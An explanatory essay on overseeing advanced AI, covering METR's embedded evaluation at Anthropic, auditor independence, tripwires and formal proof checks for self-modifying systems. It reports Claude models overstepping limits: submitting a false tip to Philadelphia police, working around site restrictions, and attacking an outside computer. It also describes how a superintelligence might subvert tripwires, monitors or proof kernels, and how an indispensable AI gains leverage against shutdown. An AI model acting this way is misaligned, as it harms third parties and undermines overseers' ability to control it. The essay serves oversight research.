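On October 15, Anthropic announced a closer arrangement with METR. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes giving a METR team "employee-like access" to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. They may publish without prior approval. Anthropic can still remove a few kinds of information,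 such as customer data and details of model architecture, but METR may state publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. The October reviewers had started under the older terms and did not have this access.

METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier system. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* explains that evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission.

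A review team that stays inside a company can assess models without waiting for a product launch. In a June progress report, METR (2026) argued that periodically assessing a whole company looks much more promising for misalignment than the usual practice of assessing one model when it goes on sale. Anthropic never planned to sell Model 2, so a review tied to public release would have missed a model that its staff were already using to write software and generate training data.

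### The outside-auditor rules of 2026

Governments have begun to expect outside checks too. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed in September 2026, companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on December 3 that six of them, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the auditors may have to start work before the standards are set.

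California passed laws in 2026 on verification organizations and AI evaluators. Australia's prudential regulator for banks and insurers criticized point-in-time assurance, which amounts to one-time certification. Bank regulators already use an alternative, placing permanent examiners inside the largest banks, and Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to that practice.

### Whether the auditors are independent enough

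SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison with bank examiners a month before the arrangement began, because a bank cannot remove its examiners, whereas METR's authority at Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows it. SE Gyges also doubted METR's independence, because METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. SE Gyges argued that METR would probably have to withdraw over conflicts of interest if it were subject to the rules for financial auditors.

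The October agreement addresses part of this criticism, because a company that cannot veto a report has less power over its author. But METR could still lose its access, and that possibility could influence an evaluator even if no one at the company mentioned it. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether that had happened. However, METR has repeatedly published criticism of Anthropic's reports while depending on Anthropic for material.

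METR has less of a financial conflict of interest than most auditors. It is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies have given it free use of their models, which it uses for research and engineering as well as testing. Commercial auditors hired under the Accord may depend on their clients much more directly. There is good evidence from pollution auditing that this dependence matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. These auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. False reports of compliance fell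 sharply, and the factories then polluted less.

The remedy worked partly because someone could measure the chimney's smoke again. Nobody can recheck a finding about a model's values so directly. Random assignment and central payment would still remove an auditor's reason to please the client, but they would not show which auditors were right.

### Whether six people can keep up

Even completely independent auditors might have too much to review. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomed the arrangement but argued that six people cannot audit a leading AI company. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents while also designing their own tests, and to leave some things unreviewed. Krell wants the number of embedded auditors to grow as the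 models become more capable.

AI makes the mismatch worse. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about twelve times as productive. People are poor judges of their own productivity, as METR's earlier work on similar surveys suggests, so the figure may be far too high. Taken literally, it would mean that six auditors working without AI could produce about half as much as one such employee. Auditors can use AI as well, but if they rely on the audited company's models, they have to trust the systems they are supposed to be checking. (A later section discusses AI auditors.)

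### The case for licensing verifiers

Many of these problems come from letting the audited company set the terms. Clark and Hadfield (2019) proposed a different structure in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*. Governments would license private regulators and require AI companies to buy oversight from one of them. The government would decide what results the regulators must achieve and could revoke the license of any regulator that failed. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic.

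Licensing could give an auditor the permanence that METR lacks. A company required to use a licensed verifier could not respond to a bad report by ending all outside access, and the license could specify what records the company must provide. Competition might also draw more people and money into auditing than a nonprofit can attract through donations. But companies might shop for the most lenient verifier. Gujarat's auditors also worked in a competitive market, and their reports improved because of random assignment and rechecking.

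A licensing agency would also need enough expertise to tell a good verifier from a bad one. The FAA had legal authority over Boeing but depended on Boeing's engineers to tell it what mattered. An agency that could not judge a model's alignment might only check whether verifiers had the right credentials and followed the right procedures, which would not solve the problem of evaluation awareness.

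Licensing seems worth pursuing because it would improve independence and access, where voluntary arrangements are weakest. It would do less to improve capacity, and it could not make a test reliable if the model recognizes that it is being tested. It would also need rules for what happens after a bad finding. Under the present arrangement, METR can publish its view that a model has become too dangerous to use, but Anthropic decides whether to stop using it.

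## Tripwires: conditions fixed in advance that stop a system or reopen its approval

A tripwire is a condition that people agree in advance will stop a system, restrict it or trigger a new review. Without one, a company can still argue about what to do after a bad audit, and the people arguing have usually invested a great deal in the system.

### From shutdown tests to if-then commitments

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "tripwire" in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about how people might control an AI far more capable than themselves. He meant a diagnostic test, run without the AI's knowledge if possible, that shuts the AI down when it detects danger. *Superintelligence 13*, a set of reading-group notes on the book, explains that the test might examine behaviour, ability or content. Developers could combine it with a "honey pot", a staged temptation, such as an apparently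 unguarded network connection, meant to reveal an AI with bad aims.

These tests work best if the AI doesn't recognize them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now distinguish tests from real use more often than a year earlier.

AI companies later adopted a milder version of the idea. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes "if-then commitments", under which a company must have safeguards Y in place if its model has capability X, and must delay the model only if those safeguards aren't ready in time. Capability X is the tripwire. It might be the ability to help a novice build a biological weapon, and the safeguards might include strong protection against theft of the model's weights.

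Karnofsky suggested choosing as tripwires capabilities that might arrive fairly soon, require difficult safeguards and carry a real chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion. Each should also be specific enough to guide the design of a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that is practical to run. For the weapons example, the model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task of equal difficulty. Most existing tests were far easier. A model that fails an easy test is probably not dangerous, but passing one is only weak evidence of danger. A model that passed a limit eval might still be harmless, but no practical test could show that, so Karnofsky argued that developers should assume a strong possibility of danger.

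Capability tripwires are suited to deciding whether to release a model. An AI steward would probably have crossed several of them before it was appointed, so it would need tripwires based on its conduct.

### What the companies have promised

Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, who describe most such risk management as voluntary. Laws have begun to rely on these frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, explain that California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. In the EU, companies that sign the AI Act's code of practice must give their frameworks to the AI Office.

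Anthropic replaced its framework with a third version in February 2026. METR's review indicated that by November the company's models were close to the threshold for automated research or already past it. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were delaying some releases and pausing some training, which the industry had come to call "pacing".

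Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers gave the initial scores and two more reviewed them. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% on one it treated in an exemplary way, and phrases such as "we may consider" scored lower than firm promises. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice among the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%.

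Several criteria concerned whether a company would keep checking after it had set its thresholds.

| Commitment | Highest score | Companies at 10% or below |
|---|---|---|
| Test models' capabilities on a regular schedule | 100% (Anthropic) | 7 of 12 |
| Account for improvements made after training | 50% (Anthropic, Microsoft) | 7 of 12 |
| Check that safeguards still work | 43% (Anthropic, OpenAI) | 6 of 12 |
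| Track outside changes, such as more capable attackers | 50% (Google DeepMind) | 10 of 12 |
| Look for new kinds of risk after release | 50% (Meta, Cohere) | 9 of 12 |

Commitments to halt development were also weak, and no company scored above 50% for a policy of halting when its safeguards fall short. OpenAI's framework commits the company to halt further development at its critical thresholds but does not address withdrawing a model already in use.

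These scores rate written frameworks, and a company may do more or less than it writes. A framework could also score well while setting its thresholds too high to catch anything. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, and SaferAI, which produced the study, had helped write the third-ranked framework, from the Emirati company G42. Anthropic's score applies to its May 2025 policy, not the version that replaced it. Still, more than half of these companies had made no real promise to measure their models regularly, so they could cross their own thresholds without knowing.

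### Five parts, any of which can fail

A working tripwire has five parts. The table illustrates them with an invented rule that suspends a steward's emergency powers if the steward issues more than five emergency orders in a year.

| Part | Example | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A measurable condition | The number of emergency orders | The steward gets the same results with ordinary orders |
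| A threshold set beforehand | More than five in a year | Somebody raises the limit as the count approaches it |
| A watcher | A registry that records every order | The registry relies on the steward's own labels |
| A response | The steward's emergency powers lapse | Nobody else is ready to handle an emergency |
| Authority to carry it out | A court can enforce the suspension | The court depends on the steward for its own work |

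If a tripwire needs all five of its parts to work, and each works 90% of the time and fails independently, the whole tripwire works only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

Thresholds are easy to move because the people who set them often have to meet them. Stelling and colleagues note that a draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyberattack skills. The final framework, published in August, left the thresholds out.

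### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. It wrote that it remembered seeing someone matching the description near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic thought the model seemed to be producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, but said further analysis might change that view.

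On October 9, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had submitted a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website and taken other unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic calls this "persistence", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). The company judged the real-world impact minimal.

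Of the five parts, the arrangement's condition failed first. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. In a separate test, Anthropic told the same model to stop before the final submission, but it submitted several times because it expected another confirmation page. An instruction to a model is a tripwire only if something other than the model checks whether it complied.

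Detection took longest, at 72 days. Anthropic found the tip on September 28 and told the police nine days later, on October 7. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic had begun reviewing transcripts on July 23, five days after the tip, but it was then examining cybersecurity evaluations. By the end of August it also had a classifier, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that watches for a model trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly obtaining internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, so it combines a condition, a watcher and a response. It would probably still have missed the tip, because this test was supposed to use the internet. The only check that worked in time was on the police website, which marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it.

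Anthropic responded quickly to what it found. In July it stopped all cybersecurity evaluations on the day the review found signs of unauthorized access. That stop did not cover the process that had sent the tip, and Anthropic shut that process down only after discovering the tip in September. In October the company suspended live internet access for all internal evaluations.

An earlier case shows what can happen when a system has no way to stop. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke the target of a hacking exercise, which made the task impossible. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports that the model tried to leave the task eight times and could not. It then looked for other ways to finish and attacked an outside organization's computer, apparently believing the computer was part of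 the exercise. Anthropic disclosed the attack in September, about eight months later.

Anthropic also does not seem to have decided beforehand how many unintended actions, or how serious, would end live testing. Its condition for restoring internet access is vague too. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that access will stay off until the company has confirmed that its measures "reliably catch behaviors like these". Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards* reports that new blocking tools stopped all the reported cases in a test. But the developers already knew those cases. Even if the tools stopped ten out of ten new, independent cases, their miss rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

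Anthropic could easily suspend the tests on its own authority, because they were its own and stopping them cut off no customers. Nobody outside the company could have demanded a stop, because nobody outside knew. On the day of the report, US officials said they were now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties and address such incidents, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. That requirement should shorten the nine days but not the 72.

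### Slow drift under a fixed threshold

A tripwire suits sudden change because a jump is easy to see and gives people an obvious moment to act, whereas slow change may never give them one.

Suppose a society's newly appointed steward settles 10% of important decisions without consulting any official, and this share then rises by three percentage points a year. A tripwire reopens the steward's approval if the share has risen by more than five points since the appointment.

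| Year | Share decided without officials | Rise since last year | Rise since appointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 3 points | 3 points |
| 2 | 16% | 3 points | 6 points |
| 5 | 25% | 3 points | 15 points |
| 10 | 40% | 3 points | 30 points |
| 20 | 70% | 3 points | 60 points |

The tripwire goes off in year 2 if overseers compare each year with the original baseline, but it never goes off if they compare each year with the year before.

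Comparing against the original baseline also makes drift easier to distinguish from chance. If overseers estimate the share from 400 sampled decisions a year, a three-point rise in one year could easily be sampling error. After ten years at that rate, the rise is 30 points, while the sampling error is only slightly larger.

OpenAI's framework uses a fixed baseline of this kind. One of its thresholds for AI self-improvement is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. If research sped up by 40% every year, it would always be 1.4 times as fast as the year before, but in the fifth year it would pass five times its 2024 speed. Stelling and colleagues also found clauses whose baseline moves with competitors' behavior. OpenAI and Anthropic both allowed themselves to judge their safeguards partly by how much risk the company added beyond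 what competitors were already causing. If every company does this, standards can fall across the industry without any company looking worse than its competitors.

But a fixed baseline counts legitimate change as drift. If the legislature asked the steward to settle more decisions alone, the alarm in year 2 is false. Overseers would then want to reset the baseline, and if they reset it after every alarm, they are back to measuring one small step at a time. It seems better to keep both comparisons, the annual one to detect jumps and the original one to measure total change, and to let only the legislature reset the original baseline, after it has seen how far the steward has moved since its appointment.

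Even this works only if somebody chose the right thing to measure. The people judging the alarm will also have changed, and officials who started work in year 15 may regard 55% as normal.

### When a society cannot afford to stop

Suppose an alarm has a chance p of being real, stopping the steward would avoid harm H if it is, and stopping costs C either way. Overseers who weigh these should stop if

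p · H > C

Let H be 100 and C be 1. Stopping is then worthwhile if there is more than a 1% chance that the alarm is real. With the better of the detectors described earlier, about one alarm in twelve (8.3%) was real, well above that threshold. Now suppose that C grows by 10% a year as officials retire and institutions reorganize around the steward. After about 22 years C passes 8.3, and an alarm from the same detector no longer justifies stopping. Overseers who reason sensibly will then ignore the alarm, even though nobody has weakened the tripwire.

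H would probably grow as well, since a steward that runs more can do more harm. If H grew as fast as C, the calculation would give the same result every year. But in practice, an outage does its damage the same day and the public knows whom to blame, whereas the harm from leaving a bad steward in place is uncertain and may come after the officials have left. Even the FAA, which had a projection of more crashes, waited for a second crash before grounding the 737 MAX.

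*Superintelligence 13* quotes a review by the critic Brian Clegg, who thought that Bostrom had neglected simple ways of turning an AI off, if necessary by shutting down the power station that supplies it. That is a fair point about an AI in a laboratory, but shutting down a steward's power station would also cut power to hospitals, and the steward may be running the station.

Dependence also changes the steward's incentives. Another of Bostrom's methods of control is to make cooperating in the AI's interest. The threat of a shutdown does this only as long as the AI has reason to believe that people would carry it out. The company that supplies the steward gains the same leverage, and could resist an unwelcome review by pointing out what a suspension would do to pensions and hospitals. This can happen without bad aims at the start, because a steward can make itself indispensable just by being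 good at its job.

An automatic shutdown that nobody can cancel would make the threat of a shutdown believable again. It would also make every false alarm a national emergency, and after one, a government would be strongly tempted to raise the threshold for triggering a shutdown.

### Making it cheaper to stop

The more promising remedies lower C. One is graded restriction, in which a weak alarm triggers a mild response. Overseers might first require an official's signature on one class of decisions, then freeze updates, then withdraw a single power, and only then suspend the steward. If a signature rule imposes a burden of 1 and would prevent harm of 50, a 2% chance that the alarm is real is enough to justify it. Anthropic's October measure was of this kind, since its models lost live internet access but kept working. However, a mild restriction stops only some kinds of harm, and it might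 warn a steward with bad aims that somebody suspects it.

Another is a tested fallback, such as an earlier certified version of the steward or simpler systems that can keep essential services running. The fallback needs regular trials under full load. Stelling and colleagues credit Nvidia's framework with promising regular safety drills, which few of the other frameworks match. An earlier version of the steward is the most convenient fallback but probably the least reliable, because it may share the fault that caused the alarm.

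The last is to keep people able to do the work. Officials might continue to handle a random 5% of cases, which would also give overseers the comparison group that drug regulators lacked for rofecoxib. This would maintain officials' skills, but they would face twenty times as much work on the day they took over, so a society would still need a plan for which services to drop.

Keeping officials able to do the work themselves costs money every year and shows no benefit until an emergency, so it is an obvious target for cuts. A service that loses 3% of its trained officials each year will have lost half of them after 23 years, though no single year's loss is large enough to attract attention. The service's ability to run without the steward therefore needs its own tripwire, measured against the original baseline. If officials could once run hospital admissions unaided for a month and can now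 manage only a week, the steward's powers over hospitals should shrink until officials can manage a month again.

### Tripwires against a superintelligence

The technology writer Kevin Kelly, also quoted in *Superintelligence 13*, expected people to reprogram AIs whose decisions they disliked, and thought it highly improbable that an AI would lock them out. Anthropic's response in October fits his expectation well. The company found behaviour it did not want and began changing Claude's training, and nothing suggests that Claude resisted. But Kelly's remedy requires people to notice the bad decision, and in that case noticing took ten weeks, even with a relatively small model and a crude mistake.

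Bostrom was much less confident in tripwires, which he regarded mainly as a temporary safeguard during development. He doubted that they could constrain a full superintelligence, because it would be hard to be sure that such an agent could not subvert them. It could exploit every part listed in the table above. It might keep its conduct just below the threshold, influence what the watcher sees, or persuade whoever holds the authority that the alarm is false.

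*Superintelligence 13* adds that tripwires and similar methods seem only to stall a superintelligence, letting someone else's unconstrained system overtake the careful developer's. The notes acknowledge that this may be too pessimistic, since a constrained AI could still be useful enough to help people reach a more stable situation. The delay is harder to rely on when an AI steward has a thirty-year term, because its overseers would have to find a better way to check it while it was already in charge.

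## Checking a stronger system by formal proof

Overseers who cannot follow a steward's reasoning could still check its conclusions by requiring it to prove them. Mathematicians did this with an AI's work in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge found the proof with Claude and admitted he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out.

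The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Reading it at one line a second, forty hours a week, would take more than two years. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who develop and use the language, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that this version passed its checks a day later.

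The checkers were certain that the argument was correct, although nobody could yet follow it in full. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted this lack of full understanding in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

### How a small program can check a long proof

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 2,021 takes some trial and error, but anyone can confirm that 43 and 47 work with one multiplication.

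Lean does something similar for mathematical arguments by recording every inference, however trivial. A small program called the kernel checks that a fixed rule of logic permits each recorded step. One rule takes a proof of "if A, then B" and a proof of A, and produces a proof of B. To apply it, the kernel only has to confirm that the two A's are the same. The hard parts are deciding to aim for B and thinking of A, and the prover has already done them. Subramanian's MIT lecture notes, *Lean* (2026), explain that users have to trust only the kernel, so the proof can come from anyone. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independently written kernel checked the whole Riemann proof in less than 28 minutes.

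An AI without a valid proof could try to pass in several ways, and the community checked for them. It could add an assumption, so they listed every axiom the result depends on and found only Lean's three standard ones. It could prove a different theorem under the same name, so they put the intended statement in a separate file and used two tools to confirm that the proved theorem matched it. Because Lean is also a programming language, the proof files could contain code that interferes with the checking, so they ran the kernels on an exported copy of the proof that could not run code.

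The last possibility is a bug in the kernel. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that this arrangement worked well for years, until AI models became good at finding bugs in 2026 and some people wondered whether an AI might exploit one instead of writing the proof. Breitner had not seen an AI try this unless somebody asked it to. Still, the worry led Breitner to build con-leche, a checker with a formal proof, relative to standard set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof. Con-leche was one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof.

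Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. That would be a serious conflict of interest if the verdict depended on Claude's judgment, but the verdict depends on programs that anyone can run without Claude, and dozens of people reported compiling the code themselves.

Checking the shorter proof is the closest thing in mathematics to recertification after an update. Almost all the text had changed, but the theorems were identical. Nobody had to work out what was different or trust the people who had shortened the proof. The final comparison took five hours, and six kernels accepted the result.

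### Proof-carrying code

George Necula and Peter Lee applied the same division of labor to software in 1996 and called it "proof-carrying code". A user who wants to run a stranger's program first publishes a safety policy. The user's software then derives a formula from the program's code that is true only if the program obeys the policy. The stranger has to prove the formula, and the user only has to check the proof.

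Suppose a policy lets a program read only the 100 entries of a table, numbered 0 to 99, and the program contains the line "if i is less than 100, read entry i". If i is never negative, the formula is that i lies between 0 and 99 whenever it is less than 100, which is easy to prove. If somebody removes the test, the formula becomes "i always lies between 0 and 99". That is false, so it has no proof, and the user's software rejects the program without the user having to find out who changed the code or why.

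AI has made such proofs much easier to produce. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes a system in which AI models supply proofs about cryptographic code already in use. The Lean kernel checks every proof, so a mistake by the AI cannot get a false claim accepted. In *Lean*, a talk by the language's chief architect, de Moura (2026) reports that an AI rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, for any file under about a gigabyte and at any compression level. Testing could not establish this because there are too many possible files to check.

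Later testing nevertheless found a fault in the program's archive-header parser, which no proof covered, and another in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses.

### A proof for every change

A society could put its steward under the same rule. Before any self-modification took effect, the steward would have to prove that the new version still had a stated property P, and a kernel outside its control would have to accept the proof. If the first version has P and every change preserves it, every later version has P too.

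This would be a much stronger guarantee than the leakage certificates for language models, where a small allowance for each update adds up over the years. With this guarantee, the six-hundredth monthly update would be as safe with respect to P as the first. Singh's result that a finite assessment cannot limit later behaviour would not apply, because a proof can cover behaviour that nobody has observed. To cover drift through memory, the proof would have to hold regardless of what notes the steward had stored.

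The overseers cannot instead rely on software to work out by itself whether P survives each proposed change, because the theory of computation shows that no program can do this for every possible change.

### Rice's theorem and the next self-modification

Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. In 1953, Henry Rice extended this result to every property that depends on what a program does, not how it is written, and that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. The theorem applies to "never misuses an emergency power" but not to "contains fewer than 100 lines", which is a property of the program's text.

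Gumbau Mezquita (2026) applies Rice's theorem to self-modification in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. The paper treats an agent as a program and self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor. The question is whether an algorithm can determine, for every program, whether the successor has the same status, safe or unsafe, as the original.

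The argument assumes that some agent, q, is safe now but unsafe after its next change. It also assumes that a program that never does anything counts as unsafe and has an unsafe successor. For any program M, we can then build an agent that first runs M privately and, if M ever stops, behaves exactly like q.

- If M stops, the agent is equivalent to q, so its status changes at the next modification.
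- If M never stops, the agent never does anything. It is unsafe before and after, so its status stays the same.

An algorithm that could always tell whether the status changes could therefore always tell whether M stops, which Turing showed to be impossible.

Gumbau Mezquita uses this to conclude that no algorithm can tell whether a system already known to be safe will still be safe after its next change. The problem is that in the second case the agent was never safe, so nobody would have certified it. In the paper's own example, a program counts as safe if it always produces an answer, and the modification rule always destroys that property. Anyone who knows that the current version is safe therefore also knows that the next one won't be, and the only hard question is whether the current version is safe.

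The conclusion does follow from a different construction. Suppose the current version is harmless, but its next update would replace it with one that runs a program M and then misuses a power if M stops. The update is safe exactly when M never stops, so no algorithm can judge every such update correctly. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) uses nearly the same construction, with a program that solves a puzzle and then opens a safe.

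Gumbau Mezquita's broader conclusion, that only a system that has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate, is too strong. A question is undecidable when no single procedure settles every case, but people can still settle many of the cases. For example, an AI proved that one particular compression program does not lose data, even though no algorithm can decide this for every compression program.

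Under the paper's broadest theorem, any bounded verification scheme that never rejects correct evidence can be fooled forever. The theorem assumes that the verifier judges a system only by its behaviour on a finite set of inputs. That is a fair description of testing, so the theorem is a good reason not to rely on testing alone. A proof checker instead checks an argument that can cover every input at once.

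### What the proof requirement gives up

Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a designer can escape the theorem by allowing only a small, fixed set of changes, though this limits self-improvement somewhat. He is more doubtful about proof-carrying code, on the grounds that nothing guarantees the repeated certification in general. The kernel does guarantee that any proof it accepts is correct, but nothing can guarantee that every good change the steward might want to make has a proof short enough to find.

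*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no gate can be both sound and complete. A gate is a procedure that always reaches a decision on whether to accept a proposed update. It is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts every improvement. The proof uses an update that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. A sound gate has to reject this update and so loses a real improvement.

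The result still holds if the gate uses random coin flips and makes occasional errors, because a deterministic program could try every sequence of flips and recover a perfect gate. It also holds if the gate only has to find some improvement among the proposals, without judging each one.

| Gate | Can it approve a bad change? | Can it refuse a good one? |
|---|---|---|
| Demands a proof that the kernel accepts | No, if the statement and the kernel are right | Yes |
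| Approves unless a trial run of T steps shows a violation | Yes, if the violation comes later | No |
| Permits only a fixed set of changes, proved safe in advance | No, on the same condition | Yes, anything outside the set |

Pérez-Acle shows that overseers with unlimited time could catch every violation of a prohibition by watching long enough, but no procedure could eventually clear every program that complies. A longer rulebook would not solve this, since any sound rulebook of n bits fails to clear some compliant program of about n bits. A time limit makes every question answerable, but a checker that is always right must run some programs for nearly the whole limit. For a steward with a thirty-year term, that could mean simulating thirty years of government before approving an update.

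Another danger of judging updates by a bounded score is that the measured score can rise while the true score falls. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which this happens at every step. For example, if each update gains one point on the tasks the gate measures and loses two on tasks it does not, then after 50 updates the measured score is 50 points higher and the true total is 50 points lower, even though every update met the gate's standard.

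The theorems do not establish how much a steward would lose to a proof requirement, which is an empirical question. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that the obstruction comes more from adversarial programs than from typical ones. A steward's changes would not be random programs, but the requirement rightly puts the burden on the steward. An honest steward could design its changes to be easy to prove. The gate would refuse any change too convoluted to judge, so a dishonest steward would gain nothing by proposing one.

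Pérez-Acle also observes that a gatekeeper can do its job without a verdict on every program, if it has a checkable list that contains everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse. A society could decide which changes are essential, such as security repairs and new tax rates, and design the steward so that those changes always come with short proofs.

The set of provable changes can also grow. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to an inequality that a computer can check for one whole number after another. A program that ran these checks, and misused a power only if the inequality failed, would have been safe all along, but before November 2026 no gatekeeper could have had a proof of this. Now the program could carry one. Finding the proof took a more capable prover, but the kernel would check it in the same way as any other proof.

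For the systems that developers actually build, though, a strict proof requirement would block nearly every retraining. Proofs have so far succeeded for conventional code, and nobody seems to have proved anything comparable about how a large language model behaves. One compromise is to prove something about a simple layer around the model, for example that in the new version every payment still passes through the code that enforces the spending limit. Like runtime assurance, such a proof would not depend on what the model had learned, but it would cover only the powers that people had thought to put behind the layer.

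### Supervisors above supervisors

Gumbau Mezquita argues that if no fixed algorithm can judge every change, having a second AI supervise the first, and a third the second, will always leave the top supervisor uncertified. A supervisor weaker than the system it checks will have blind spots. One that is strong enough will also be a general, self-modifying system, so nobody can certify in general that it will still supervise correctly after its own next change. Any supervisor added above it has the same problem.

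The argument depends on the supervisors modifying themselves. The paper gives a reason why a supervisor must be able to represent whatever the first system might do, but it assumes that a supervisor must also rewrite itself. Overseers could instead prevent a supervisor from changing itself. It would still be unable to judge every program, but overseers would not have to predict what it would become.

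Proof checking avoids more of the regress, because the checker can be far less capable than the system it checks. Con-leche's correctness rests on a proof that other programs can check. People still have to trust set theory, a compiler and some hardware, but mathematicians have examined set theory for more than a century, and it does not learn. The regress returns when overseers need judgment rather than proof, and then it matters how well weaker supervisors do in practice, which the next section covers.

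### The Löbian obstacle

Another difficulty arises when the steward itself has to be confident in its successor, as Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013).

Imagine an agent that acts only when its proof system, T, proves that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. It cannot check the successor's actions one by one, because the successor will face situations that nobody has foreseen. It therefore has to reason in general terms: the successor will act only if T proves the action safe, and whatever T proves safe is safe. The second half of that sentence is the trouble. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that, for any statement S and any proof system T strong enough for ordinary arithmetic,

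if T proves "if T proves S, then S", then T proves S

Let S be "this action is safe". If the agent could prove that T is trustworthy about the action, T would prove the action safe, whatever the action was. A system that could prove itself trustworthy in this way would approve every action, so a sound system can't prove this about itself. The agent therefore can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does, even though the successor looks no more dangerous than the agent.

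The simplest partial answer is to have each generation approve a successor that reasons in a slightly weaker formal system. Adding the principle "whatever T proves is true" to a system T gives a stronger system that can justify relying on T's proofs, and repeating this step gives a series of stronger and stronger systems. An agent that starts 600 levels up could approve one successor a month for fifty years, each one level below the last, until the final successor could approve no others. This resembles the FAA's limit of validity, except that it counts changes instead of flights. Oddly, it also requires a self-improving system to become a less powerful reasoner with each change.

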